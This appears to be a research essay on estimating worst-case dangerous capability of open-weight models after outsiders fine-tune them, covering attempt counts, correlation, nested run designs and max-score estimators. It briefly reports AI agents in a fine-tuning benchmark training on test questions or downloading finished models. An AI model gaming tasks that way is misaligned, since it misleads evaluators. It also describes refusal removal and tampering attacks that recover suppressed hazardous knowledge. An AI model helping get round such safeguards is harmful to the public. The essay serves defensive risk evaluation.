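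*Birbal*, the winning team's paper (Jindal, Rajpoot and Parikh, 2024), reports that the top three final scores in one track were 0.58, 0.42 and 0.38. The scores combine the rates at which each entry beat the others, and these win rates can differ widely even when accuracy differs only slightly. On general knowledge, the winner's accuracy was 63% and the runner-up's was 69%, but their win rates were 0.42 and 0.87.

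The runner-up used a larger model. The winner and the third-placed team both started from Mistral 7B, so their accuracies are easier to compare. Jindal and colleagues also entered two other versions of the same model, trained on more examples for fewer epochs.

| Test | Mistral 7B before fine-tuning | Winner (200,000 examples) | Same team, 400,000 examples | Same team, 700,000 examples | Third place |
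|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64% | 63% | 62% | 62% | 64% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 56% | 59% | 41% | 46% | 57% |
| Inferring cause from correlation | 46% | 61% | 55% | 56% | 50% |
| Competition mathematics | 2% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 5% |
| Judging character traits | 68% | 89% | 79% | 81% | 74% |

The choice of recipe made almost no difference on general knowledge, perhaps because models acquire such knowledge mainly in pretraining, but it made a large difference on other tests. The winner led the third-placed team by 11 points on causal inference and 15 on character traits. The winning team's own three recipes differed just as much. They were up to 18 points apart on common misconceptions, and in grade-school mathematics the winning version scored 44% while the 400,000-example version scored 61%. Of the three, only the winning version got past the first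 round. With just one run, the team could easily have picked one of the others.

The first round used public tasks and the second used hidden ones. The winner came 20th out of 57 submissions on the public tasks and first on the hidden ones. Saroufim and colleagues found almost no correlation between public and hidden scores (−0.08 in one track and 0.18 in the other). They suggest that teams had overfitted to the public tasks, or that the two sets measured different skills. The first round had also removed the weaker entries, which would lower the correlation among those that remained. The hidden tasks were of new kinds, so this was a harder check than retesting a winner on fresh questions of the same kind.

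In *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe an entry that instead fell from seventh of 33 teams on the public tasks to 11th of 17 on the hidden ones. They partly blame measurements that returned no value. But they had also chosen their entry from seven versions using 50-question tests, on which one more correct answer adds two percentage points.

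Many of the other entries failed for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. More than half did not build as submitted, and the organisers had to repair them. About 30% ran out of time and scored zero on the unanswered questions.

In a much larger contest, more than 4,000 teams fine-tuned the same model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, to solve reasoning puzzles. The contest limited the size of their adapters but not the computing power they used for training. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* reports that one entrant fell from second place on the public questions to sixth on the private ones, and that resubmitting an entry could move its score by a few points.

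The teams were far from independent. One participant published his methods during the contest, and the top three teams all extended them. Copying like this makes attempts more alike, but it also lets improvements accumulate, so the best attempt can be better than any team would have produced alone.

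## Deciding which outside attempts to count

An evaluator has to choose N before release, when there are no outside attempts to count. The evaluator could base it on one of three groups of people. The largest is everyone who will ever fine-tune the model for any purpose, including customer service, translation or role-play. A much smaller group works in the dangerous domain for any purpose, which in biology would include drug companies, university laboratories and firms that sell laboratory software. The smallest group is people who intend harm.

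The average and standard deviation must describe the same group that N counts, whichever group the evaluator picks. Suppose 10,000 people fine-tune a model for unrelated purposes, and their versions average 40 on the invented test. Another 50 specialists with no harmful intent train it for work in the dangerous domain, and five people train it to cause harm. The versions from each of these two smaller groups average 50. Scores in all three groups have a standard deviation of 4, and the attempts are independent.

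| Group | Attempts | Average score | Chance that at least one reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated purposes | 10,000 | 40 | 0.3% |
| Harmless specialists | 50 | 50 | 27% |
| People who intend harm | 5 | 50 | 3% |

An evaluator who counted all 10,055 attempts but assigned them all the specialists' average would conclude that someone is almost certain to reach 60. One who counted only the five malicious attempts would put the chance at 3%. Most of the risk in this example comes from the specialists, if someone who would misuse their work can get it.

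The big group matters more if its scores vary more. If its standard deviation were 5 instead of 4, its chance of producing a score of 60 would rise from 0.3% to 27%, as high as the specialists'. Its scores could vary this much if some people improved the model's general reasoning and its dangerous skills improved as a by-product. An evaluator therefore needs at least a rough idea of how ordinary fine-tunes score on the dangerous-capability test before leaving them out.

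### How harmless work reaches people who intend harm

METR's example of a biology start-up that publishes its retrained model shows how this can happen. A malicious user can remove any refusals the start-up left in the model. That user needs far less skill than the start-up's engineers, who have already done the difficult part. Many people already publish models with the refusals removed. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed a modified Qwen model with "Uncensored" in its name and 1.73 million downloads.

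Publishing only the recipe helps a malicious reader less than publishing the weights. The reader still needs the hardware and skill to repeat the training, and may get a worse result, since the original score may have been partly luck. If the start-up publishes neither, its success adds nothing to what others can do unless someone steals or leaks the model.

In the example above, the chance that malicious users get a version scoring at least 60 is 3% if the specialists publish nothing and 29% if they publish everything and malicious users find it all. If each specialist's model has a 50% chance of reaching malicious users, whatever its score, the chance is 17%. In reality, a model's score probably affects whether it gets published. A company may be keener to publish its best model, or it may notice that the model has become dangerous and keep it private.

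Many published models go unnoticed, often including the best ones. Their obscurity offers some protection against a casual user who takes whatever is popular, but much less against someone willing to test a few dozen biology models. An evaluator therefore shouldn't discount published work heavily just because it is obscure.

### Whether a red team can stand in for outsiders

Some evaluators would leave the harmless specialists out. Josh Clymer argues for this in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, where he discusses red teams, the people a developer hires to misuse its model and see how much damage they could do. He thinks a red team only needs to be more capable than the malicious people it stands in for. He imagines 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try the same thing and would also be more skilled.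 The contractors would not be more competent than the whole open-source community, but they can read about any better fine-tuning method it publishes as easily as the terrorists can, so they stay ahead of the terrorists.

The arithmetic supports Clymer if malicious people use only their own attempts. Suppose the 100 contractors work separately and make one attempt each, and 20 malicious outsiders do the same. Even if the outsiders were just as skilled, the chance that one of them had the best result would be 20/120, or 17%. (If the contractors worked together on one run, it would count as a single attempt, and the outsiders' chance would be 20/21.) If 200 equally skilled specialists also publish their models, the chance that the best available version comes from outside the red team rises to 220/320, or 69%.

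Clymer's argument concerns published methods, which a red team can copy. With open weights, outsiders also publish finished models, most of which don't exist until after the release. A red team in 2026 can't test a model that a start-up will build from the same weights in 2027, or use a training method that hasn't been invented yet. Clymer partly allows for this by restricting his argument to cases in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and he grants that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". His remedy is to repeat the evaluation as methods improve, which depends on the model staying on the developer's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can also repeat its evaluation, but it can't withdraw the model if the result is bad.

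The opposing argument is that a developer that says its model can't do something assumes it has already tried as hard as anyone will after release. This is seldom true, since a few people test a model for a few weeks and then a vast number of people use it for months or years. As with gpt-oss, OpenAI called its tests of the closed model o1 a lower bound, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He also quotes METR, which had improved o1's performance considerably by adapting the tools around it but still judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such as mistakes in using those tools.

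Evaluators can make up for having less time than users if they have some other advantage, such as a version of the model that never refuses or permission to fine-tune it. This can be a large advantage with a closed model, but it disappears on the day an open-weight model is released, because outsiders can then fine-tune the model themselves and remove its refusals. OpenAI also planned to learn about o1's abilities by watching how people used it, which isn't possible when people run downloaded weights on private computers. The argument from effort is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones.

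Counting all use after release exaggerates N, the number of outside attempts, because nearly all of that use is ordinary. Even a million requests for recipes would not show whether the model could help make a weapon. Only attempts that could raise the model's score on the dangerous-capability test should count.

Clymer is right that a harmless person's private success doesn't matter, and the argument from effort is right that attempts continue long after the red team has finished. For an open-weight model, a reasonable N includes all malicious attempts, and any harmless specialists' attempts that are likely to become public, over the whole period in which people will find the model worth modifying. That period may last several years. It could be shorter if people switch to better open models, but a developer that relies on this is making an argument about marginal risk.

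### Counting derivatives

The number of derivatives, or models that people have made from an existing one, is the closest thing to a public count of outside attempts. Alibaba's Qwen family has more than any other. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. Alibaba's own figure, according to Fortune (2026), is over 300,000. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* noted the discrepancy. Part of it may come from derivatives hosted elsewhere, since Hugging Face counts only those on its own site. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* points out that Hugging Face's download figures also exclude platforms such as China's ModelScope.

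Neither figure is close to N for a single release. Alibaba says the Qwen family contains more than 460 models, so Hugging Face's count works out at roughly 330 derivatives per model, but a popular model may have thousands and an obscure one hardly any. Large models probably have fewer. According to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's report, models with more than 100 billion parameters, a class that includes gpt-oss-120b, account for just 1% of downloads among models of known size.

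Many derivatives are meant to make a model easier to use, not to improve it, and they don't normally make it more capable. Some are quantised copies, which store each parameter with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and others are conversions to a different file format. The Unsloth account, the third-largest source in Hugging Face's report, publishes quantised builds and builds prepared for other people to fine-tune.

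Other attempts never appear in the count. Companies keep many fine-tuned models private, and someone planning a crime has good reason to do the same. Even public models can be hard to trace. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how to identify which models descend from which, used only models whose uploaders had named the base model in a particular field on Hugging Face, which the researchers considered the most reliable evidence. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the adoption of open models, also relies on public Hugging Face data to see which models people fine-tune.

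Someone may also fine-tune a model 20 times and upload only the best result. In that case the evaluator should either count all 20 runs or, more practically, count one attempt and expect published versions to score higher on average than single runs.

The count also keeps growing. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or about 40,000, more than a quarter of the total. An evaluator who relies on an earlier model's count from three months after release will underestimate how many derivatives it eventually gets.

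An evaluator could turn such a count into an estimate of N by taking a similar earlier model, discarding its quantised and converted copies, and reading the descriptions of a random sample of the rest to see what share involve the dangerous domain. If the earlier model has 4,000 derivatives, half are copies, and 2% of the rest involve biology, the estimate is 40. The real number might be twice as high because of poor documentation, and private attempts and later growth could raise it much further, so it would be sensible to try a range of values.

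| Outside attempts | Expected best score | Chance that at least one reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.5 | 12% |
| 40 | 58.6 | 22% |
| 200 | 61.0 | 71% |

Here, a tenfold increase in N raises the expected best score by only 3.5 points, but it makes crossing the threshold likely rather than unlikely. An evaluator who reports only the expected best score can easily make a poor estimate of N seem unimportant.

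### When attempts resemble one another

The figures so far are based on the assumption that attempts are independent, but outsiders start from the same weights and often use the same public datasets and training software. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that models descended from the same ancestor resemble one another significantly. Their scores on a dangerous-capability test are likely to be somewhat similar too, though not necessarily to the same degree.

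A simple way to allow for this is to split each score into three parts:

score = average + common part + private part

The common part is the same for every attempt and the private part is different for each. Both are normally distributed around zero. If σ is the standard deviation of the whole score and ρ is the correlation between any two attempts, the common part has variance ρσ² and the private part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Picking the best attempt takes advantage only of the private parts, because the common part raises or lowers every score by the same amount. So if m is the expected best of N independent attempts, in standard deviations above the average, then

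expected best score = average + m × σ × √(1 − ρ)

For 1,000 attempts, m is 3.24. The effective number of attempts is the number of independent attempts that would have the same expected best.

| Correlation between attempts | Expected best of 1,000 | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 61.6 | About 320 |
| 0.5 | 59.2 | About 56 |
| 0.8 | 55.8 | About 8 |
| 0.9 | 54.1 | About 4 |

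If the results of outside attempts have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 1,000 attempts is about the same as the expected best of 56 independent ones. The correlation lowers the expected best from above the danger threshold to just below it. There is still a 99.9% chance that at least one outside attempt beats a single developer run that shares the component common to all the attempts.

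An evaluator who uses the effective number to calculate the chance of reaching the threshold can also get the wrong answer. The expected best score is the same for 56 independent attempts as for 1,000 attempts correlated at 0.5, but the chance that at least one attempt reaches 60 is 29% in the first case and about 39% in the second. The chance is higher with correlated attempts because their common part might be high, and many would then cross the threshold together. The effective number is defined by the average outcome, so it leaves out this extra uncertainty.

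Before applying any discount, the evaluator should check how the standard deviation was measured. Suppose the developer measured it by fine-tuning its own model several times with different data and methods. All those runs started from the same weights, so the common part due to the weights was the same in each and added nothing to the spread. The measured standard deviation therefore already describes only the private part and needs no discount. If σ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the developer would measure about 2.8 and correctly expect the best of 1,000 attempts to be 59.2. If it then multiplied by √(1 − ρ) again, it would get 56.5 and think the model much safer than it was.

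A discount is appropriate when the standard deviation comes from a more varied collection than the attempts in question, such as fine-tunes of many different base models, or runs that used many datasets when most outsiders will use the same one. In the second case, some outsiders' attempts will also be more alike than others. A thousand attempts might consist of 50 recipes, each repeated with tiny changes. Counting the 50 recipes would then be a better guide than counting all the attempts or assuming the same correlation between every pair of attempts.

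Some experimental evidence suggests that different ways of modifying a model tend to succeed or fail together. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all trained to forget hazardous biology. They tried 11 ways of recovering the knowledge, five using only prompts and six altering the model itself, and recorded how much each raised the score on a multiple-choice test. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors behind many measurements, and found that three factors explained 89% of the variation in the results. In a second experiment, with nine versions that differed in how they handled harmful requests, three factors explained 96%.

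Resistance to one kind of modification is therefore quite informative about resistance to others. But the evidence is narrower than the percentages suggest. The 11 methods could yield at most 11 factors, and the nine versions in the second experiment could yield at most eight. All the models were derived from one small model. The experiments also concerned existing knowledge that had been suppressed, whereas an outsider may want to teach a model something new.

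An evaluator who wants to use these results as a discount faces a more important problem. Che and colleagues measured how success varied from one model to another. A developer's runs on a single model would have much of the similarity they found anyway, so it would not justify reducing a standard deviation measured from those runs.

Their fine-tuning results also varied a good deal. One forgetting method held up against eight of nine fine-tuning set-ups, but the ninth raised the test score by more than ten percentage points. An evaluator who had picked one of the nine at random would probably have concluded that fine-tuning barely worked. The model's training had damaged it so badly that it struggled to write fluently, so nobody would have much use for it. All nine set-ups came from the same research team, and unrelated outsiders would presumably try a wider range.

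### When attempts build on one another

When people copy a good model to improve it, the best score can be higher than it would be from the same number of independent attempts.

Suppose ten outsiders fine-tune the original model independently, and their expected best score is 56.2. Ten more people then start from the best of those models, and their changes to its score have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The expected best score rises to 59.2. Another ten start from the best model so far, but improvements are getting harder to find, so the standard deviation of their changes is only 1. The expected best score rises to 60.8, compared with 58.2 for thirty independent attempts on the original model.

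The example assumes that people can tell which version is best and that they build on it. The neglect of good models on Hugging Face suggests that this often doesn't happen. But it doesn't have to happen often, because one well-publicised success in the dangerous domain could become the starting point for everyone who follows. In NVIDIA's contest, similarly, the leading teams extended a single participant's published method.

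Building on other people's derivatives is already common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that 7% went to models that had gone through two or more rounds of derivation. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* traces examples through three rounds of fine-tuning.

People can also merge models by combining the parameters of several fine-tuned versions into one, for example by averaging them. If one outsider trained a model to understand laboratory protocols and another trained the same base model to plan long tasks, a third could try to combine the two skills without further training, even if the first two had never heard of each other. A merged model can be worse than its parents, but merging takes little compute, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of models. For example, 50 published versions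 can form 1,225 pairs. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* includes merged models in its family trees as children with more than one parent.

These pairs are not 1,225 independent attempts, since each model appears in 49 of them. But an evaluator who counts only the 50 originals, and then reduces that number because they resemble one another, accounts for how copying lowers the maximum but ignores how it raises it. Unless there is reason to think outsiders won't share their work, it is safer to treat the independent figure as a middle estimate than as an upper limit.

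## Planning the developer's runs

Besides choosing N, an evaluator has to estimate how widely outside scores will vary. No outside scores exist before release, so the developer has to make a set of runs that vary about as much as outsiders' attempts will.

### What to vary

Two attempts on the same model can differ in their training data, training method, settings such as training length, random seed, and the people doing the work. Repeating one recipe varies only the seed, which is usually the smallest source of variation in results.

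In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to compare recipes for training models on mathematics problems. For each recipe, they estimated the highest pass rate it would reach with unlimited computing power. Across three runs of one recipe, this estimate varied by at most 0.015. Changing the numerical precision in one part of the model raised the estimate from 0.52 to 0.61.

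The same change made little difference once the researchers had combined it with their other improvements. The effect of one choice can depend on all the others. A developer that changes one thing at a time from a single recipe may therefore see little variation in results, even when outsiders who start from other recipes see a lot.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues studied five small models in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) and found that resampling the data changed scores the most. Randomising the starting weights usually produced less than half as much variance, and repeating the search for good settings produced about as much as randomising the weights. Each resampling also changed the test questions, so the small size of the tests, rather than the training data, could account for much of the effect. But an outsider who collects a new dataset changes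 the data much more than resampling does. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible.

Seeds can cause more variation than other sources. In an experiment on speech models, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) combined three seeds with three levels of compression. The seed explained 85% of the variation in the measure of fairness between ethnic groups, but compression explained 88% and 91% in the measures for gender and age. Developers should therefore measure how much variation each source causes on their own tests.

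Repeating a recipe with new seeds is still useful for learning how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Ordinary error bars cover only the variance from the choice of test questions, and in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between seeds was about twice as large.

Results can depend on who chooses the training strategy. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 attempts by AI agents to fine-tune small models. Each agent favoured one method, whatever the task. Claude Code usually began by training all the weights, while Codex CLI usually began with adapters. The agents changed strategy in only 2.1% of the steps from one training run to the next. In a follow-up experiment, an agent adopted all 22 of a second agent's suggestions about details but none of its 21 about strategy. When a human told the agent to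 switch strategy partway through, it scored up to 17 points higher than when it carried on alone with the same remaining budget.

Human teams may be more flexible, but they too have favourite tools, and a hundred runs by one team may never include the method another team would have tried first. The gpt-oss study relied on one company's staff and training system. Adding people helps less if they work together, so a developer that wants variety should keep its teams apart. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of AI agents that worked on one model for days converged on a single body of training data.

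### A nested design

A nested design measures several sources of spread at once. Several teams work separately, each team devises several recipes, and it runs every recipe with several seeds. The design is called nested because each recipe belongs to one team and each seed to one recipe. Each score is then a sum:

score = overall average + team effect + recipe effect + seed effect

Suppose the effects are independent and the variance on the invented test is 6 between teams, 9 between one team's recipes and 1 between seeds. The total variance is 16, which gives the usual standard deviation of 4. With five teams, three recipes per team and two seeds per recipe, the developer makes 30 runs and calculates three variances from the scores.

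| Variance between | What contributes to it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds of the same recipe | Seeds | 1 |
| Recipe averages within a team | Recipes + seeds/2 | 9.5 |
| Team averages | Teams + recipes/3 + seeds/6 | 9.17 |

The developer can then calculate the recipe variance, 9.5 − 1/2 = 9, and the team variance, 9.17 − 9.5/3 = 6. This is called a variance-components analysis, and *Brittlebench* (2026) uses it to separate the effect of changing a question's wording from the differences between questions.

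Using only one team would miss part of this spread, but less of it than repeating one recipe would. The table assumes that each design happens to give the correct average of 50.

| Design | Standard deviation it measures | Expected best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe, many seeds | 1.0 | 53 |
| One team, many recipes | 3.2 | 60 |
| Many teams | 4.0 | 63 |

Five teams are too few to estimate the spread between teams precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the team averages would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value, and extra seeds would hardly narrow it. A developer that only wants the total spread would do better with 30 teams making one run each, if it could find them. Nesting runs within teams helps the developer find out where the spread comes from, and so what to vary next.

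AI agents could supply extra teams cheaply. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune a small model for a particular test, at a cost of up to about $30 in processor time plus the agent's fees. In a follow-up, Lim and colleagues had three agents each make three attempts on the same model. The agents averaged 65%, 50% and 43% in grade-school mathematics, and 32%, 45% and 13% in programming. By the nested calculation, differences between agents account for more than half the variance on both tests, although three agents give only a rough estimate. The best agent in mathematics was not the best in programming, so a developer can't assume that the strongest team on one test will be the strongest on another.

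Agents also need supervision. Rank and colleagues caught some of them training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of making their own. Lim and colleagues used an older model in their experiments partly because newer ones gave erratic results or trained on the test.

Adding runs does not average out the effect of a choice that all of them share. If all five teams use the developer's training software, for example, their results can't show what someone with different software would achieve. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same point about AI evaluations generally, and recommends either averaging over different designs or reporting how the result changes with the choice.

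### One large run or many small ones

A developer with a fixed budget can put it all into one large run or divide it among many small ones. On the invented test, one attempt has an expected score of 50, and the best of 20 has an expected score of 57.5. One run that costs as much as those 20 is therefore better only if the extra training adds more than 7.5 points.

The developer may sometimes need to make a long run. Khatri and colleagues found that some recipes led early on but fell behind as computing power increased, so short runs can put recipes in the wrong order as well as give scores that are too low. A well-funded outsider might also make a long run, and many short runs would not show what a long one could achieve. In Rank and colleagues' tests, the best agent averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the models' official versions, which typically take thousands of GPU-hours to train.

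But low-budget runs can beat a developer's own version on a narrow target. One agent got Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, on which Google's own version scored 67%. Google's version was a general product, like the official versions in Kahana and colleagues' study, so the comparison makes the agent look better than it is. However, someone who wants a model for one dangerous task also has a narrow target.

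Small pilot runs can help a developer choose which recipes to try in larger runs. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models from scratch, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three seeds. About 80% of the time, results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a model with a billion parameters. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes predicted no better with the same amount of computation.

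If scores are normally distributed, pilots that rank 80% of pairs of recipes correctly have a correlation of about 0.81 with full-size results. On the invented test, pilots that accurate would capture most of the benefit of trying 20 recipes.

| Plan | Full-size runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one recipe at random | 1 | 50 |
| Pilot 20 recipes and run the best in full | 1 | 56 |
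| Pilot 20 recipes and run the best three in full | 3 | 57 |
| Run all 20 in full | 20 | 57.5 |

Pilots for fine-tuning may be less accurate than this, since Magnusson and colleagues studied pretraining. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight change in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. They argue that a fair comparison tunes the settings for each recipe. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) fine-tuned ten models on ten datasets each and found that a dataset's effects depended heavily on the model. A short run on the model awaiting release is therefore probably a safer pilot than a full run on a smaller model from the same family.

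*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains that only larger runs can show whether small-scale results carry over. The developer should therefore also run a few randomly chosen recipes in full, including some that did badly as pilots. It needs these runs anyway to measure the spread, because the pilot winners' results average too high and usually vary too little to represent outsiders' results.

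Early results can also show which long runs are worth finishing. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and accurately predicted its performance at 100,000. The choice of curve was important, because fitting a power law, another common type, to the same data gave a predicted eventual pass rate of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%.

### TamperBench

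*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched much more systematically. It tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine types of modification. Eight were kinds of fine-tuning, including two that used only harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal representation of a prompt without changing the weights. For each model and type of fine-tuning, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose later ones, for a total of 6,720 fine-tuning runs. The study did not search settings for the ninth type because each run took seven or eight times as much computation.

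To find the worst case for each pairing, they discarded every version whose score on a general-knowledge test had fallen by more than 10% of its original value. From the rest, they picked the version whose answers were rated most harmful on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model's worst case scored above 0.74.

Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one type of fine-tuning scored 18% on the general-knowledge test, down from 59%, and would have been of little use. Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% produced more harmful versions, especially of two small Qwen models.

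The results also depended on the data and the type of modification. In a separate experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best of 70 trials scored about 0.63. Adding two more training algorithms to the search did not raise the best score, but a training set nearly 50 times as large raised it to about 0.7. One type of fine-tuning was the most harmful for 14 of the 21 models, so an evaluator who tried only that type would have missed the worst case for the other seven.

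TamperBench measures compliance with harmful requests, not new skills. Its 40 trials share the same data and method, and each can build on the last, so they are more like one persistent outsider than 40 separate ones. A developer that copies this approach should retest the best result of each search on fresh questions, count it as one attempt, and estimate the spread of results from searches designed by different teams.

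Even 6,720 runs leave most possibilities untried. For a single model, ten datasets, five methods, ten combinations of settings and three seeds would require 1,500 runs. Casper and colleagues point out that testing everything is impractical, and that nobody yet knows which configurations a good stress test needs and which are redundant. They also say that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning and neglected other changes, such as merging models or removing some of their parameters. Until the redundant configurations are known, drawing recipes at random from a broad list makes sense, because a random sample at least supports a statistical claim about the untested recipes.

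### What clean runs can establish

Suppose none of a developer's n runs reaches the danger threshold. If the runs are independent and each has probability p of reaching it, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest value that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of the developer's 30 runs crosses the threshold, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that any given run crosses it is 9.5%. If outside attempts are as likely to cross as the developer's runs, this result is still compatible with a near certainty that at least one of 100 independent outside attempts will cross.

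| Clean runs | Upper limit on the chance per attempt | Upper limit on the chance that any of 100 outside attempts crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The developer needs about 5,840 runs without a crossing, or 58 for each outside attempt, to show with 95% confidence that 100 outside attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing any crossing. At $3 per GPU-hour, the top of Rank and colleagues' range, 5,840 runs of ten GPU-hours would cost about $175,000. If each run took 4,000 GPU-hours, about the length of Khatri and colleagues' shorter experiments, the total would be about $70 million. Thirty runs from a nested design would also establish less than the table shows for thirty runs, because runs that share a team or recipe are not independent.

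For a large model, then, a developer realistically needs an advantage over outsiders, a statistical model of the tail, or both, in addition to sampling.

The developer may need far fewer runs if its runs score higher on average than outside attempts. If scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for everyone, and the developer's runs average one standard deviation above the outsiders', about 270 clean runs would support the same claim about 100 outside attempts. With a lead of two standard deviations, 29 would be enough. The developer would have to show that it has that lead, perhaps by paying independent teams to fine-tune the same model and comparing the results. The calculation also assumes that scores remain normally distributed far above the average, where 29 runs provide almost no data.

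A model of the tail uses the scores themselves, whereas counting only the runs that cross the threshold treats a score of 59 the same as a 40. Thirty runs that all scored below 52 are much more reassuring than thirty that include a 59, but to quantify the difference, the developer has to estimate how quickly scores become rarer above the highest one it has seen.

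## Estimating the best result from the runs in hand

Suppose a developer has made 30 runs, expects 1,000 outside attempts, and wants to estimate the best score among those attempts. Statistical formulas can estimate the best of N scores when N is no larger than the number of runs made. For larger N, the developer has to assume how the tail of the score distribution continues above the highest score observed, and that assumption can change the estimate by 20 points or more.

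### The best of fewer attempts than the developer made

The best of N independent attempts has the distribution F(y)^N, but the developer doesn't know F. The formula in *Show Your Work* replaces F(y) with the share of the developer's runs that scored y or less. If the B scores run in order from x₁, the lowest, to x_B, the highest, then

expected best of N = sum over i of xᵢ × [(i/B)^N − ((i − 1)/B)^N]

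The term in square brackets is the chance that xᵢ is the highest of N scores drawn at random with replacement from the B scores.

Tang and colleagues proved that this estimate is too low on average whenever N is above 1 and the scores vary. Repeated picks cause the problem. Three picks from five runs may include the same run twice, which leaves only two different scores to choose the best from. Their corrected formula averages the best score over every possible group of N different runs:

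expected best of N = sum over i of xᵢ × C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(B, N)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table shows both formulas applied to five runs that scored 40, 44, 47, 50 and 58, with N = 3.

| Score | Weight in the 2019 formula | Weight in the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 44 | 5.6% | 0% |
| 47 | 15.2% | 10% |
| 50 | 29.6% | 30% |
| 58 | 48.8% | 60% |
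| **Expected best of three** | **53.0** | **54.5** |

The corrected weights are easy to check by hand. Five runs form ten groups of three, and the best score is 58 in six of them, 50 in three and 47 in one.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one case. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares the two formulas with a third that is even more biased, which gives 52.1 on the five scores. In simulations with 30 runs, the corrected formula's estimates varied most from sample to sample, and the 2019 formula had the smallest average squared error. The researchers then trained two text classifiers 100 times each, repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of the results, and used each formula to pick the better classifier. The corrected formula picked the wrong one more often than either of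 the others, so they recommend the 2019 formula.

Their advice suits a researcher comparing two models, because a bias that lowers both estimates partly cancels out. A developer comparing one model with a fixed danger threshold has no second estimate to offset the bias, so the model would look safer than it is. Their comparison also set N equal to the number of runs, where the corrected formula returns the highest score and varies most. For a safety claim, the corrected formula is the better choice, provided the developer also reports how uncertain the estimate is.

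Neither formula can give an answer above 58 for these five runs, whatever N is. The corrected formula works only up to N = 5, because five runs contain no group of six. The 2019 formula gives 57.1 for the best of ten and 58.0 for the best of 1,000, which a reader could mistake for a ceiling. A normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation as the five scores has an expected best of about 70 for 1,000 attempts. *Show Your Work* makes no claim about more tries than the researchers made.

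### How uncertain these estimates are

The bootstrap, a common way to put error bars on an estimate, draws new samples from the scores already observed. OpenAI used this kind of resampling for its hacking tests. The bootstrap works badly for a maximum because no resample can contain a score above the highest one observed. Tang and colleagues simulated 50 runs at a time and found that, for N = 20, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true expected best only about 70% of the time.

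Lourie, Cho and He (2023) showed in *Show Your Work with Confidence* that estimates without reliable error bars can be misleading. They took two samples of 25 runs from the same experiment. In one sample, the estimates showed one text classifier overtaking another as the number of tries grew. In the other sample it never did, and neither set of estimates gave any sign of the disagreement.

Their remedy starts with upper and lower limits on F that hold at every score simultaneously. Raising these limits to the power N gives limits on the distribution of the best of N, and therefore on its median. If scores are independent and vary continuously, the resulting bands contain the whole true curve with exactly the intended probability, whatever the shape of the distribution.

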